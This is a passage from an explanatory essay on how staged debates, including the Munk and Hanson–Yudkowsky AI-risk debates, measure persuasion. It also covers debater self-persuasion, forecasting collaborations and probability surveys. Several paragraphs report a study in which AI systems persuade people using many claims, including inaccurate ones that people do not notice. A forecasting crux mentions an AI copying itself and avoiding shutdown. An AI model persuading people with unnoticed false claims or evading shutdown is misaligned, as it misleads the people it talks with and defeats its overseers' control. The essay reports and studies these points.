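Another reader there noticed that undecided voters could create an underdog effect without any persuasion. If an audience starts at 20 percent for, 60 against and 20 undecided, and the undecided choose at random, it ends at about 30 to 70. The motion's share of decided votes rises from 25 to 30 percent, although both sides gained ten points and the official result is a tie. Tabarrok's chart and Drutman's analysis both use decided votes, so some of the underdog advantage they show may come from the measure.

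### Tactical votes and missing voters

A few insincere first votes can change a result, because each person who first votes for the other side before switching to their own moves the margin between the two swings by two votes. Gene Epstein of the Soho Forum described a debate on December 8 that the negative side won by 2.43 points. Someone on that side had published a message on Substack proposing that supporters game the vote. In an audience of 400, five people could have produced that margin.

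Epstein had no evidence that the message affected the result, since only a handful of people read it, but the forum's website labels the outcome "open to question". He treats any margin below five points as a tie, a rule that applies to 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. He also expects tactical voters to cancel out because both sides have them, though this is a weaker assumption when only one side has publicly asked for them.

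People who vote only once cause a similar problem, which affected an early debate about AI. In 2011, Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement in AI, would quickly control far more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reported that Yudkowsky led 45 votes to 40 at the start and trailed 32 to 33 at the end. Hanson had therefore "won", though he added that contrarians usually win such votes.

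Both men had fewer votes at the end than at the beginning. A reader pointed out that the margin moved by six votes while 20 votes disappeared. Another reader said that the recording described the missing voters as undecided, in which case the debate mainly made people less sure. If they had gone home early instead, the result could depend on who left.

### Who is in the room, and what happens afterwards?

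Even an honest count covers only the audience, which Drutman called self-selected and unrepresentative. This limits how far the results generalise and can also favour one side. A reader of Caplan's post gave the example of the Soho Forum, whose audience probably leans libertarian. Opponents of immigration there may be less attached to their view than supporters, who are likely to hold a firm and considered one, so opponents would be easier to convert. The same speeches could produce the opposite swing with a different audience. The reader proposed asking people how confident they are before and after the debate, which would also help with Tabarrok's puzzle.

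The votes have no control group either. Everyone hears the same debate, so nobody can tell how the audience would have voted after different arguments, other speakers, or an hour of thinking quietly about the motion. Experiments can make such comparisons. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, researchers showed people a staged debate about vaccination with someone who denied the science. They varied whether an advocate for science answered or stayed silent, and whether the two camps were equal in number or one outnumbered the other by five to one. Watching the debate worsened people's attitudes to vaccination, but a rebuttal reduced the damage. The researchers could attribute that difference to the rebuttal because some participants saw the debate without one. The participants were mostly women of about 20, so the size of the effect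 may not carry over to a ticket-buying audience, but the same design would work with one.

The second vote also comes within minutes of the closing statements. One of Hanson's readers at Overcoming Bias argued that an audience can't weigh complicated arguments that fast, and that people probably vote for whichever side's points they remember best. The reader suggested asking again a week or a month later. No such follow-up was found for any of the debates described here, so it is unknown how many people who changed their vote kept their new position. Hanna Rosin, who debated in "Men Are Finished", the debate with the largest swing on Drutman's list, later changed her mind on the issue, according to Shore Fire Media.

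## Can a staged debate settle a technical question about AI risk?

A debate could help with a technical question by showing the experts exactly where they disagree, or by moving the audience towards the better-supported view. The 2023 Munk Debate on existential risk is a good case for examining both, because several people who work on AI safety watched it closely and wrote about what went wrong.

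### Did the speakers discuss the same question?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion, listed five ways in which the two sides talked past each other:

- Yann LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely spread through a modern city but are still a constant worry for the fire chief.
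- All four speakers drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could lead to it. The motion mentioned neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.
- They also drifted into policy. Byrnes considered the risk very serious but was weakly against a proposed ban on training large models, so the two questions can have different answers.
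- Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumes the motion is false, since a 10 percent chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it were a distraction.
- Both sides chose arguments partly for the mood they conveyed, which Byrnes thought was probably a good way to win and a bad way to find the truth.

A more precise motion would fix some of this. One of Byrnes's readers suggested debating whether developers should release powerful AI openly or restrict it, a practical disagreement that LeCun had raised at the start of the debate.

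But the main disagreement Byrnes found between himself and LeCun was technical. LeCun believed that his proposed design for human-level AI would produce subservient AI, while Byrnes believed it would produce AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. Other arguments depend on who is right. For example, LeCun argued that good people's AI would stop bad people's AI, but that argument fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that stays under control. An audience can't judge a design like that in an evening. A commenter on Karl von Wendt's account of the debate noted that none of the speakers had discussed the research on what AI can and can't do in any depth, mainly because it would have been too technical for the public.

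Observers can sometimes work out the structure of a disagreement afterwards. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to analyze what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It concluded that they differed mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over moral values. That is encouraging for public discussion, although a guest on a long podcast has far more time to explain a position than a Munk debater with a six-minute opening statement.

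### Do simple arguments beat complicated ones?

Von Wendt thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the weaker case but came across as convincing, and attributed this to rules of thumb, such as the familiar one that people always fear new technology and the fears turn out to be exaggerated. The opposing argument takes longer to explain. It includes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so a machine might understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else. Von Wendt suggested that speakers explain this framework at the start, along with why past experience is a poor guide to something new.

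A commenter replied that Tegmark had used a rule of thumb too, when he described weapons growing deadlier, from sticks to guns to bombs. Von Wendt answered that Tegmark's argument didn't depend on it. The commenter regarded both historical comparisons as legitimate but weak evidence, which seems fair. Simple rules are often right, and von Wendt uses one to dismiss emails from strangers offering ten million dollars.

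Some viewers attributed the result to how well the debaters argued. A commenter who described themselves as an AI doom sceptic thought LeCun had presented his case well, Tegmark had relied too much on speculation and appeals to authority, and Mitchell had made some good arguments but was underprepared. The commenter rated Bengio the best of the four. A reader of Byrnes's post who was worried about AI complained that Bengio and Tegmark had never explained step by step how a catastrophe would happen. If these viewers are right, the motion's supporters may have lost votes because they argued badly, and better preparation would help.

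Von Wendt also offered a theory that he called highly speculative. LeCun thought human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, while Mitchell thought it would not arrive in the foreseeable future. LeCun may have seemed reasonable and moderate by comparison. If so, their team benefited from a contradiction that should have counted against it, since they could not both be right.

### Can debaters admit that they are wrong?

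Nathan Young, who organises events and has been trying to improve debates, thinks speakers worry too much about how they look to the audience to concede a point. At The Curve, an AI conference, he moderated two debates more firmly than usual and gave each speaker blocks of time to control the discussion. In one, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to transform the world within a decade, debated Sayash Kapoor, who expects slower and more ordinary change. In the other, the policy writer Dean W. Ball debated the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young judged the debates "okay but not great". Both took a long time to reach the central issue, and Ball and Weil said they hadn't really understood each other's position beforehand.

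Young then tried to shift status away from the speakers. At LessOnline, a gathering for online writers, a "king" or "queen" chose the topic, two "knights" argued about it for ten minutes, and a "fool" asked questions. The knights seemed less attached to their positions, perhaps because they were partly playing a role. A session on the future of the Democratic Party worked even better. Its host, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessOnline, decided who spoke and asked about whatever interested him. Young now suspects that a well-informed questioner who insists on answers matters more than the choice of speakers. This is one organiser's impression, unsupported by votes or surveys, but it would be easy to test.

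A debater may also be sincerely unable to see the other side's point. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international student competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random just before each debate, so any difference in belief between the two sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. The researchers then asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 percent of UK citizens surveyed in 2018 saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area.

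Before they knew their sides, the two groups had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group was more inclined to believe the facts that suited its side, and their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points. Each group also thought its side of the motion was more likely to win in most of the other rooms, where its own skill could make no difference, and these estimates differed by 6 points. After the hour-long debate, the gap over facts had narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence had widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 euros to 50 had no clear effect. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their side.

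These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Speakers in an AI debate also differ from students assigned a side at random, because they usually chose their position years ago. Still, if 15 minutes can shift a student's view of the facts, an expert's confidence on stage is poor evidence that the expert is right. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs matched the side they had drawn, so sincere conviction may help speakers win whether or not they are right.

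### Does persuasiveness track truth?

The most direct recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The experiments also had a control group, which debate votes lack, whose members chatted with an AI about something neutral.

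The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. On average they moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further still. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. When canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised over three times as much extra money.

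Speed explains much of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its advantage and tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from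 accurate ones.

The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so they can't prove that volume caused the persuasion. A staged debate also differs from these private chats: debaters get equal time, which removes the advantage of speed, and an opponent can challenge false claims, which nobody did in the chats. But correcting a claim usually takes longer than making it, and two minutes of closing remarks are not enough to answer a dozen. John Donvan told WNYC that debaters who face an opponent "have to bring reality" because otherwise they lose. For that to happen, the opponent or the audience would have to catch most false claims, and this evidence suggests the audience can't be relied on to do so.

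Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people again months later, which the debate organisers apparently have not done. Among those who answered, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Opinions formed in a theatre may last longer than those formed in a paid survey, but if they fade at a similar rate, little would remain of even a large swing.

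### What has happened to the predictions?

Some of the speakers' forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2016 Martine Rothblatt predicted, according to Open to Debate's transcript, that billions of conscious machines would exist in roughly 30 years, or by about 2046. On the other side, Andrew Keen thought it absurd to expect conscious robots within five or ten years. The ten years ended in March 2026, and nobody has shown that a machine is conscious. Keen's prediction was always likely to hold, though, and the lack of a definition, which Jaron Lanier pointed out, makes it hard to test. Lanier's own warning about unemployment had no date and depended on how companies chose to treat the people whose work AI relies on.

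A prediction from the 2023 debate has held up worse. In von Wendt's summary, Mitchell said that AI would remain subhuman for a long time. She gave no date and may have had a broader kind of intelligence in mind, but two years later AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI out-argued champion debaters in writing and made new contributions to theoretical physics. Bengio and Tegmark thought that superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or 2028 at the earliest.

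Neither audience vote could record any of this, because the ballots offered no way to give a date or a probability. Someone who expected human-level AI by 2028 but trusted LeCun to keep it docile would have voted against the Munk motion, and so would someone who agreed with Mitchell that it was far off. Mitchell's mistake therefore doesn't show that the people who voted with her were wrong. At most, the votes recorded whether people left more or less worried, or more or less trusting, than they arrived.

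### Hearing the other side

Donvan defends the format on different grounds, telling WNYC that the goal "wasn't to change minds so much" as to let people hear a side they might not have heard. After a debate on gene editing, he said, listeners really need time to think about the trade-offs.

Some people in AI safety value debates for a similar reason. One commenter on von Wendt's account thought the Munk Debate mattered because existential risk had become a subject that respectable people could argue about in public, and no longer only on specialist forums. The commenter thought winning and losing was the wrong way to look at the debate, and a swing of a few points either way doesn't change whether the subject can be argued about in public.

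Some evidence suggests that debates get people to listen. The students studied by Schwardmann and colleagues could list more arguments for the other side after the debate than before it, even though the two sides still held different beliefs. These students were speakers, and an audience with less at stake might learn more. Organisers could easily test this by asking people, before and after, to write down the best argument for the side they oppose. A vote for or against a motion is an odd way to measure listening, because someone can understand the other side much better and still disagree with it.

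### Asking for probabilities

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results from a more informative questionnaire, used at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

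About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both answers for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The matched answers show that 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 didn't change. Newcomers moved most: of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up.

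On another question, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. A simple vote for or against would have recorded the three-point rise and missed the larger rise in strong agreement.

The survey is weak evidence that the arguments were good. It had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker whose case it measured, and people who go to hear about a book with that title are hardly typical. Their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. But the survey's method would be easy to use in a two-sided debate.

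A single probability can also leave out how much someone doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. Most of the uncertainty about AI risk is of this kind, so a single number may misrepresent what someone believes. The word "poses" in the Munk motion was similarly ambiguous, since voters could take it to mean either that AI probably will threaten humanity or only that it could.

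### Giving the experts more time

Perhaps experts would agree if they had weeks to talk and no audience to impress. In April and May 2023, just before the Munk Debate, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

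At the start of the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 percent, and the worried group's was 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent, and many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Yet each group could summarise the other's case well. Byrnes complains that people talk past each other. Clearing up those misunderstandings is worthwhile, but in this project two groups that understood each other still differed by a factor of more than 150.

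The project found where the worried group and the sceptics differed. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

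Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of about 23 points by only 1.2. Unlike any vote on an AI motion, the exercise produced a list of observations that should move each side, and by how much.

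An earlier and larger tournament also failed to produce agreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Experts in other fields have had more success when they design research together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could run studies to test their disagreements, which isn't possible for forecasts of what AI will have done by 2100.

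Kokotajlo and Kapoor, who faced each other in one of Young's debates, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three co-authors in November 2025. The title refers to the rival forecasts that the two camps had released that April. A joint article like this doesn't need a winner, and both camps can approve every sentence.

Some of the questions will be settled as events unfold, though perhaps not the one people care about most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 forecasts to come due from the 2022 tournament. On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad gold medal, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Across all 38 questions, however, the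 two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.
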